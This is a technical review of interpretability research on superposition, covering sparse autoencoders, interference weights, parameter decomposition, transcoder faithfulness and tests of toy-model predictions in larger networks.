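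The audit also limits what we can conclude from the random controls. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the scores for written descriptions against known features, because both need real language. When a random control matches a trained autoencoder on one of these tests, the control may have learned useful features, or the test may be insensitive to them. The synthetic benchmark can expose a bad test, but a test that passes there could still fail on a language model whose features are organised differently.

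Simpler methods avoid some of these problems when researchers already know what they are looking for. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that logistic regression on activations beat probes on autoencoder latents, even with scarce data or noisy labels. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and difference-in-means steered language models better than autoencoders did. These methods need labelled examples or a named concept, so they do not replace autoencoders for discovering unknown features, but they are a strong baseline for any claim that an autoencoder helps with a known one.

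### Agreement between training runs

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, some researchers ask instead whether repeated training finds the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Chanin, found that only about 30% of features were shared between runs with different random seeds. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and latent values, apart from their order and sign.

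If two runs find different dictionaries, at least one has not found the true set of features, but agreement between runs does not prove that they have found it. In the animal example, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so every successful run might converge on the same misleading animal latent.

Classical dictionary learning may recover known features better. It alternates between finding the best sparse combination of directions for each input and adjusting the directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this method on data with known features, combined in ways that did not occur in training. Starting from a TopK autoencoder's directions, the method raised the match with the true features from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. Starting from random directions, it began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The autoencoder had therefore learned useful directions,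 but not the best available dictionary. The comparison covers small numbers of features, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which also uses sparse coding, still considers it unclear when autoencoders recover the true features.

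## Can a network's circuits be read from its weights despite interference?

A circuit is a group of features and the weights that compute some of them from others. Even with a complete list of a network's features, researchers can't read its circuits directly from its weights, because overlap between feature directions creates connections that serve no function. In toy models, researchers can identify these useless connections by removing each one and measuring the effect, but large models have too many to test. Some researchers therefore study components of the weights instead, while others replace a layer with a sparse substitute called a transcoder.

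### Connections that serve no function

In the first section's example of interference, feature 1 had the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the next layer has to copy feature 1 and reads it along (1, 0). The weight from feature 1 to the copy is 1, as it should be, but the weight from feature 2 to the copy is 0.6 when it should be 0. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such a connection an interference weight. It causes the false reading of 0.6 described earlier, but it is part of the network even when feature 2 is inactive.

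More generally, suppose that one layer writes feature i along wᵢ, a later layer reads feature j along rⱼ, and M is the matrix between them. The effective weight from feature i to feature j is

rⱼᵀMwᵢ.

The effective weights of a narrow layer cannot all vary independently. With 100 features on each side and 20 dimensions between them, at most 4,000 numbers determine 10,000 effective weights (author's arithmetic).

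Interference weights affect a network's outputs, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples. But they make the training loss worse, or at least don't improve it. If every feature had its own dimension and training continued, these weights would mostly disappear. Olah and colleagues think alignment research could probably ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced.

An attribution graph traces how the features active on a single input contributed to the output. It avoids much of the interference problem because it leaves out all connections from inactive features, but it explains the network's behaviour on that input only.

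### Removing one weight at a time

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a case where the right answer is known. They trained the reconstruction model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02, and treated it as a very simple circuit in which each output should copy one input. The ideal matrix of effective weights is therefore the identity matrix, with 100 ones on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. The actual matrix is U = WᵀW. If all the feature directions have length 1, the lower bound on overlap from an earlier section implies that the 9,900 off-diagonal entries have a typical size of at least 0.2 (author's arithmetic).

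The researchers set each entry of U to zero in turn and measured the change in loss. For the antipodal pair at p = 0.1, the first output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with an average squared error of 0.0017. Removing the weight from x₁ makes the output zero and raises the error to 0.033. Removing the weight from x₂ leaves ReLU(x₁), which is exact, so the error falls to zero (author's arithmetic). The network cannot make this second change because, with only one hidden dimension, it has no separate weight from x₂ to the first output.

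They then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the sampled data, and plotted each of its weights against its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were unrelated because the two networks had overlapped different features. When training ran to convergence, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

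Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the weights from a feature to the possible next words in two separately trained small language models. The toy model shows that interference could produce this pattern. However, Olah and colleagues stopped training early to improve the resemblance, so the match is weaker evidence than an unadjusted one would be.

Comparing networks trained from different seeds may work less well when features are correlated. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Large interference weights would therefore tend to appear between the same two sets in every network, even if the exact pairs differed.

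### When size does not separate them

In the copying model, one could find most of the real weights by keeping the large ones. This was harder in Bricken and colleagues' language model, where a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had real weights to some characters that were no larger than its interference weights to others.

Olah and colleagues looked for a toy model with the same difficulty. They replaced copying with the target

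y = ReLU(Ax + v),

where A is a fixed random matrix and v is a constant vector with every entry equal to −0.1. The network computes

y′ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b),

with separate matrices for compressing the features and reading them out. It has 128 features, 16 dimensions and p = 0.3. The matrix A has eight blocks along its diagonal, each connecting 16 inputs to 16 outputs. Within a block, about one weight in ten is non-zero, with a value between 0 and 1. Only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are therefore real, and about 38 features are active at a time (author's arithmetic).

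Some of the real weights are small because the corresponding entries of A are small, while heavy interference makes some of the useless weights large. The two groups now overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them. This model also took some tuning, because in many settings two networks either learned the same arrangement or made opposite all-or-nothing choices about individual weights. The researchers found no setting in which the desired pattern survived training to convergence.

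### Two definitions and some cheaper substitutes

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference weights. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights of a model that does not have to compress its features. The second uses the change in loss from removing a weight. These definitions can disagree. If an ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the observed weight contains −0.2 of interference by the first definition, but it counts as a real weight by the second because removing it would increase the loss.

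Neither definition is practical to apply to every weight in a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and a billion features have a million trillion (author's arithmetic). The first definition requires storing and training a table of that size, and the second requires a separate loss measurement for each entry. Olah and colleagues at Anthropic, which already trains transcoders with tens of millions of features, worry that billions may be necessary.

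They therefore tested four cheaper ways to rank weights:

- **Size:** large weights rank first.
- **Expected attribution:** weights with large average effects rank first.
- **Target-weighted attribution:** effects count for more when the feature they act on is large.
- **Frequency:** weights that often have an effect rank first.

Ranking weights by size can give a very different order from ranking them by expected attribution. By size, a weight of 0.5 from a feature active on one input in 10,000 ranks above a weight of 0.1 from a feature active on one input in ten. But if the features are equally strong when active, the smaller weight has 200 times the expected attribution (author's arithmetic).

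The researchers called a weight real if removing it increased the loss by more than 0.0001, and tested how well each ranking separated these weights from the rest. Counting the real weights each ranking selected was somewhat misleading, because missing one very important weight is worse than missing several minor ones. The results looked much more promising when the researchers instead added up the loss effects of the selected weights.

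That sum still treats each weight separately. Suppose two features are always active together with the same value, and they have interference weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to the same output. Removing either weight alone produces an error, so both look real, but removing both changes nothing (author's example). To address this, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) keeps the highest-ranked weights in the 128-feature model, sets the rest to zero together, and measures the loss as the number of kept weights varies. With the ranking learned by the paper's own method, the pruned model reached a lower loss than the original. Removing interference improved the computation, as one would expect if these weights serve no function.

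Researchers could still run exact tests on small samples of weights in large models to check the rankings that take less compute. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like informal remarks at a lab meeting, with low confidence in all of its claims.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition takes a different approach. It splits a network's weights into components such that each input needs only a few of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, and training gives the components three properties:

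1. **Faithfulness:** together they add up to the original weights.
2. **Minimality:** a few of them can reproduce the network's output on any given input.
3. **Simplicity:** each uses few directions and few layers.

For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top components and trains them to match the original output. The simplicity penalty pushes the components' matrices towards low rank.

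In the model with five features in two dimensions, the natural components are the five columns of W, so each component keeps one column and sets the others to zero. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two components because W has rank 2. APD found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine of 0.998 to the true columns, but they were about 11% too short. APD also recovered 40 features in ten dimensions.

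This decomposition removes interference weights when only one feature is active. If that is feature i, the network needs only component i, and the table of effective weights has a single non-zero entry, ‖Wᵢ‖². Interference weights come from products of different columns, so they vanish when the other components are off. If features i and j are both active, the interference between them returns (author's derivation).

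APD was expensive, since each component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full components with rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

There can be more of these subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 may be weakened by any amount. A penalty on g pushes the importance of as many subcomponents as possible toward 0.

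The stochastic method recovered the columns of W with an average cosine of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the toy model. The method found five subcomponents for the features and only two for the identity matrix, both needed on almost every input. APD failed on this model.

The methods also gave different results for the 50-neuron network trained on 100 ReLU functions, which probably does not compute in superposition. Both found one component per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons. APD also split the output matrix into about 100 components, whereas the newer method treated it as one block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because it used a poor value for the number of active components. But they had no independent ground truth for this part of the test, and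 their own method also split the block when its importance penalty was too high, although reconstruction was then poor.

### From toy circuits to language models

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging way to weaken supposedly unimportant subcomponents, whereas the earlier method weakened them at random.

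Random choices can miss rare failures. Suppose the output changes only if ten subcomponents are all reduced to less than a tenth of their strength. Independent random choices between 0 and 1 would do this about once in ten billion attempts (author's arithmetic), but an adversarial search looks for that combination. If the search fails to change the output, there is better reason to think that the remaining subcomponents produce it. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited some of the weights involved in predicting emotions and changed the model's behaviour in a predictable way.

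In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach to Qwen-3-8B, the largest model in these experiments, with about eight billion parameters. They decomposed only one weight matrix in that model and one in Gemma-2-2B, but all 72 matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 small.

Their method, ASPD, uses a shared set of latents to reconstruct the activations and to decide which weight components are on. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass through the rest of the model. To test whether components had recognizable meanings, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four text examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

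| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

ASPD also allowed more targeted edits than VPD. In Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD components chosen for their effect on one feature was 6.7 times as targeted as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

However, ASPD scales up partly by not training its components to add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues dropped this requirement because they found that it and VPD's ablation test had mixed or negative effects on their measures. ASPD's components can therefore reproduce what a matrix does on ordinary text without accounting for all of its weights. This makes ASPD more like a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their formulation. A high score for recognizable meanings does not show that the components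 are the network's own mechanisms.

### Weights that several circuits share

Parameter decomposition assumes that when circuits share weights, those weights are the sum of a separate contribution from each circuit. Olah and colleagues once assumed this too but now doubt that it generally holds.

In their example, a network must double two features that it stores as an antipodal pair in one dimension. The hidden activation is f₁ − f₂, and a single weight of 2 doubles both features. If each feature had its own doubling circuit with a weight of 2, adding the circuits would give a weight of 4 instead of 2. Giving each circuit a weight of 1 would correct the sum, but then neither circuit would double its feature by itself. The shared weight is closer to the maximum of the two circuits' weights than to their sum.

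A defender of parameter decomposition could reply that the weight is one component that serves both features. The stochastic method treats the inserted identity matrix this way, since all five features pass through the same two subcomponents. This reply is weaker when the circuits only partly share their weights. If two features overlap without being exact opposites, the best weights for them may be similar but not equal, and Olah and colleagues regard their 128-feature model as an example. The components might then add up to the right matrix without matching the circuits that a larger, uncompressed network would have.

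The objection also applies to compressed sensing, which can recover a sparse list of features from a few measurements. If compression were linear, researchers might use the same method to recover the larger network's weights, but without linearity its standard guarantees don't apply.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using a much wider layer in which few latents are active. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it models the layer's computation rather than the contents of its activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Circuits are easier to trace through transcoders because the connections between latents are linear.

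The risk is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the layer's own. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input from two ReLUs, one for each sign.

When inputs were random and sparse, transcoders recovered these two ReLUs for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training examples copies of a single example, p, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder learned a latent that detected p and produced the whole answer at once. The latents that normally handled the first three inputs changed direction so that they stayed inactive on p.

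This happens because the sparsity penalty favors the memorized answer, which needs only one active latent for p, over the true mechanism, which needs three. The original layer treats p like any other input, so the new latent describes something the layer does not do. If the layer had itself memorized p, the same latent would have been faithful.

Such a transcoder can fail on other inputs. Suppose for simplicity that no input is negative. The special latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs, while the ordinary latent for the first input computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), and similarly for the other two. The output is exact for p and when one of the first three inputs is positive and the other two are zero. But if the first two inputs are 1 and the third is 0, the transcoder outputs 0.5 for each of the first two instead of 1 (author's example). If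 such inputs are rare in training, they will barely raise the average error.

Olah proposes comparing Jacobians as well as outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For the true layer at p, each output depends only on its own input. With the memorizing latent, each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, J and J′:

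‖J − J′‖².

The full tables would take a lot of compute to calculate, so he compared their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. This removed the memorizing latent, but the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated.

Jacobian matching has its own difficulties. A transcoder could lower the penalty by using latents with large weights that are barely active, since these change the Jacobian but add little to the output. An exact match may also be undesirable when the original layer is in superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains one large effect from that feature and up to nine small ones from the others. A good transcoder should leave out the small effects. Olah calls this note very preliminary too, and presents the penalty as evidence that progress is possible.

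Replacing one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder can depart from the original computation, because it has to reproduce each layer's output. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because their latents can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a Boolean toy model with a known circuit of several steps. If feature A produces B and B produces C, a cross-layer transcoder can show A producing both B and C directly. The outputs are still correct, but a researcher checking whether the network uses B as an intermediate step would get the wrong answer.

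Many transcoder latents in language models are close copies of the model's existing neurons, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). These latents probably do describe the original mechanism, but a researcher could have found them without a transcoder. Others, such as latents for colours and for particular pairs of words, have clear meanings and no matching neuron. These are the latents that might reveal features in superposition, but it is uncertain how far the original model represents them.

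## Which toy-model predictions have been tested in larger networks?

Researchers have tested at least three toy-model predictions in larger networks: that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, that loss falls in inverse proportion to width, and that interference makes a network easier to fool. All three have some support. But nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers use measurable substitutes, such as labelled phrases, vocabulary tokens or image classes, and what each test shows depends on the substitute.

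### More features than neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models' features are unknown, so they instead used more than 100 properties that they could label in text, such as the language of a document or the tense of a verb. For each property they trained sparse probes, linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the property.

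The clearest evidence came from 21 compound words such as "social security", which mean something different from their parts. The researchers looked for neurons that responded to the whole phrase but not to either word in other combinations, and found many that did so almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

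Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", though each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" from nearly everything else in the text. This kind of code suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given word, so two are never active together.

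Neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition if the feature directions were rotated relative to the neuron axes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this and found that single neurons predicted the phrases better than random combinations of neurons did. An arbitrary rotation would not explain that advantage in these layers. The weights also fit the toy models, where negative biases suppress false readings. Large input weights combined with large negative biases were much more common in roughly the first quarter of the layers, where the phrase neurons are.

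Toy models also give each of the most important features its own dimension. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) and by 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000). The loss on other text barely changed. These ablations show that the models use the context neurons, but not that later layers use the shared code for phrases. The researchers also could not rule out that a context neuron responds to some very rare feature as well.

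Gurnee and colleagues write that a conclusive demonstration of superposition requires counting more features than neurons, which their study did not do. They argue that features must outnumber neurons because language has so many phrases and facts. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned the names of more people than that. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that any one layer has a readable direction for each name. Needing several neurons to predict a property is also weak evidence of superposition by itself. A probe for living female footballers might combine a neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "football", none of them polysemantic. That explanation fits the phrase neurons less well, because the phrases they respond to have nothing in common.

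The features at a network's output are easy to count. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) notes that the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 4,096 activations, and that the image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from 512. The directions for these tokens and classes cannot all be perpendicular. But the networks' designers chose both numbers, so the comparison gives little evidence of how many features the inner layers represent.

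Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a count for inner layers. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each latent's share sᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is then the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

If five latents have equal shares of the activation, F is 5. If one latent accounts for nearly all of it, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, it was highest in the early neuron layers and then declined, which agrees with the results on phrases. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it stayed at or below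 1, probably because the inputs are not sparse.

F can be much smaller than the number of features, because rare features hardly affect it. Suppose one feature accounts for half of all activation and 100 others share the rest equally. F is then 20, so a layer with 50 neurons would score 20/50 = 0.4, even though 101 feature directions cannot all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions (author's arithmetic). The measure can also be too high, since an autoencoder may split one feature into several latents. It is more useful for comparing layers than for proving that features outnumber neurons.

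### Loss falling with width

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law in its size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important cause. They trained the reconstruction model with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay represented about as many features as they had dimensions, while those trained with reversed weight decay, which pulled every direction towards length 1, represented all the features.

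Without superposition, the loss depends on how common the ignored features are. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. A network that represents only the m most common features has a loss proportional to the total frequency of the others, which is roughly

Σᵢ>ₘ 1/i^α ∝ 1/m^(α−1).

At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13% (author's arithmetic). The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

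With strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps instead. When one feature is active alone, the squared error on an absent feature is proportional to the square of its overlap with the active one. The lower bound from an earlier section implies that the mean squared overlap is at least about 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions, so a typical overlap in a good arrangement is about 1/√m. The ReLU and the biases remove some of the false readings, but the best biases should be about as large as the overlaps, so all the errors shrink as 1/√m and the squared errors as 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss, whatever the exact frequencies of the features.

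This argument is a heuristic, because Liu and colleagues could not solve for the best weights. Their trained networks agreed with it closely. The fitted exponent, which should be 1, was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

The 1/m law does require that feature frequencies not fall too steeply. Across their toy models, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent of the loss was approximately

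max(1, 2(α − 1)),

so it stays at 1 until α reaches 1.5. Their explanation is that only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps near 1/√m, and the rarer features have to crowd together. The total frequency of the crowded features is proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)), which gives the other exponent in the formula.

The explanation accounts for both exponents but not for why the loss follows the larger one. At α = 1.2, the crowded features' share of the loss could fall as slowly as 1/m^0.4, and the slower-falling of two terms usually dominates their sum as m grows. Yet the trained networks' loss fell as 1/m. Liu and colleagues present the formula as an observation, and their estimate of the crowded features' share is for the worst case, so it may be too high.

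They then tested the 1/m law on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, which satisfies the condition. Crowding shouldn't matter, since a model of width 1,000 has room for about 500,000 directions with small overlaps, ten times a typical vocabulary of 50,000 (author's arithmetic).

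All the tokens had directions of non-zero length, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy. Liu and colleagues also measured the loss of every model on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀.

The constant L₀ covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language. L₀ could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, but all of them shared the same C and exponent a. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results on another model family, Chinchilla, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

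The overlap result adds little to this, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, so an untrained output head would pass the same test. The exponent is better evidence, since an explanation based on ignored features predicts an exponent near zero when α is close to 1.

However, wider language models also have more layers. In these families, the parameter count grows roughly as m^2.5 and is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, so the number of layers grows about as √m (author's arithmetic). Some of the fall in loss must come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately. Another theory also predicts 1/m. If a network performs the same task m times with independent noise, averaging the results reduces the squared error by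 a factor of m. Liu and colleagues reply that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, which probably excludes large language models.

Changing superposition while holding size fixed would separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues did this in their toy models, where stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width. For language models, they point only to nGPT, which fixes the lengths of weight vectors and trains faster. But nGPT also fixes the lengths of the hidden activations, so it may train faster for another reason. They also examined only tokens and the output head, so they did not test whether concepts in the inner layers interfere in the same way.

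### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. Superposition offers a simple explanation. If many features overlap a little with a target feature, an attacker can change each of them slightly so that their effects on the target's measured value add up. Ordinary inputs rarely have this effect because few features are active and their interference has mixed signs.

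Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Changing the target and all the others by 0.05 shifts the target's reading by 0.05 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.55, eleven times as much as changing the target alone. The advantage is smaller if the limit applies to the total length of the change instead of to each part. For directions of length 1 and a total change of length ε, the largest possible shift in the linear reading of feature i is

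ε √(Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²) = ε/√Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity. With 100 overlaps of 0.1 this is 1.41ε, compared with ε for a feature that has a dimension to itself (author's derivation).

The squared shift is therefore proportional to 1/Cᵢ, which is roughly the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy models, vulnerability to attack more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were cautious about extending the result to real networks, because there are good explanations of adversarial examples without superposition.

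Their experiment changed superposition by making the features sparser, which also changed the inputs. Stevinson and colleagues designed a task with better controls. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network has to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers. The researchers can recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

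For a network that compresses its input with W_in and scores class c along the direction w_c, the most efficient change for moving the answer from class s to class t is proportional to

W_inᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Every input whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s changes a little, including inputs from other classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by a standard search that repeatedly follows the gradient. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

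When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes made the networks less robust. In another control, one class direction was forced to stay perpendicular to the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. These results show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. However, the task partly explains why no attacks succeeded when dimensions and classes were equal in number. A network with a perpendicular direction for each class can compute the sums correctly, and any change that alters its answer then alters the correct answer too.

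The same experiments suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data had strong correlations that favoured one arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The class directions took the place of the unknown features. For each successful attack, such as one that made the network mistake a truck for a car, they measured how far the change to the image pushed the score of every other class. They compared this with the overlap between each class direction and w_t − w_s. These are the average correlations between the two, leaving out the original class and the target class:

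| Images | Width 0.2 × number of classes | 0.3 × | 0.5 × | Equal to number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The toy model predicts this pattern, but part of it follows from the definitions. A class score is the dot product of the class direction with the last layer's activations, so both measurements use the same class directions. The correlation is high whenever the attack moves those activations roughly along w_t − w_s. In the narrowest CIFAR-10 network, the activations have only two dimensions, so they have little room to move in any other way. The correlations describe the side effects of attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. Unlike in the synthetic task, attacks still succeeded when the width equalled the number of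 classes, so image classifiers must have other weaknesses, perhaps in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

Vision transformers without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, weight decay reduced superposition. The results probably differ because a reconstruction network can drop rare features when weight decay shrinks its weights, while a classifier needs a score for every class and has to fit its classes into fewer dimensions.

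### Do robust networks have less superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, then adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed this in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and ordinary networks had about twice as much average interference as adversarially trained ones.

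Robustness in these models depended on more than the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dropped noticeably when features formed antipodal pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a partial explanation from the same kind of toy model. Adversarial training made networks drop more features, the dropped features had more interference on average than the ones kept, and the remaining features tended towards antipodal pairs. Robust networks may therefore have fewer overlaps between features and also avoid the most harmful ones.

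Gorton and Lewis studied a larger network, ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, because they expected an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents to do worse when there are more features to represent. More robust networks had lower error. In the ordinary network, strong attacks also increased the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features.

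Neither measurement isolates superposition. The activations of robust networks might vary in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of how much their features overlap. Attacked images might activate more latents just because they are unusual. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error. But autoencoders trained on synthetic data can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the true features, so the error does not reliably indicate how many features there are.

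Bereska and colleagues applied their entropy-based measure to the same question in several kinds of image classifier, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust. When the task was complex or capacity was limited, adversarial training reduced the number. They conclude that their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

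The two sets of results may be compatible. Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in a toy model with five times as many features as dimensions, because its capacity is limited, and in the ResNet18 networks that Gorton and Lewis studied, because recognizing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet is a complex task.

An increase in effective features also does not necessarily mean more interference. If two latents have shares of 90% and 10%, F is 1.38. If their shares become equal, F rises to 2, even though the latents and their directions are the same (author's arithmetic). A network with spare neurons could also add features along perpendicular directions. The increase is still evidence against the simple prediction that robust networks always represent fewer features. To test whether interference itself makes image classifiers vulnerable, researchers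 would have to change the overlap between features in a trained classifier and measure the classifier's robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

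## Which toy-model assumptions fail in trained language models?

Most of the toy models' assumptions fail for at least some features of trained language models. Some concepts lie on a circle or a curve instead of along a single direction, some features are active too often to be rare, and nobody has a complete list of the features. The assumption that features add linearly has held up better, because the main counterexample comes from small recurrent networks.

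### One direction per feature

In the toy model, each feature is a single number that the network represents along one direction, but days of the week seem to need two dimensions in trained language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and reconstructed a model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the seven days in a circle in calendar order, and others formed circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

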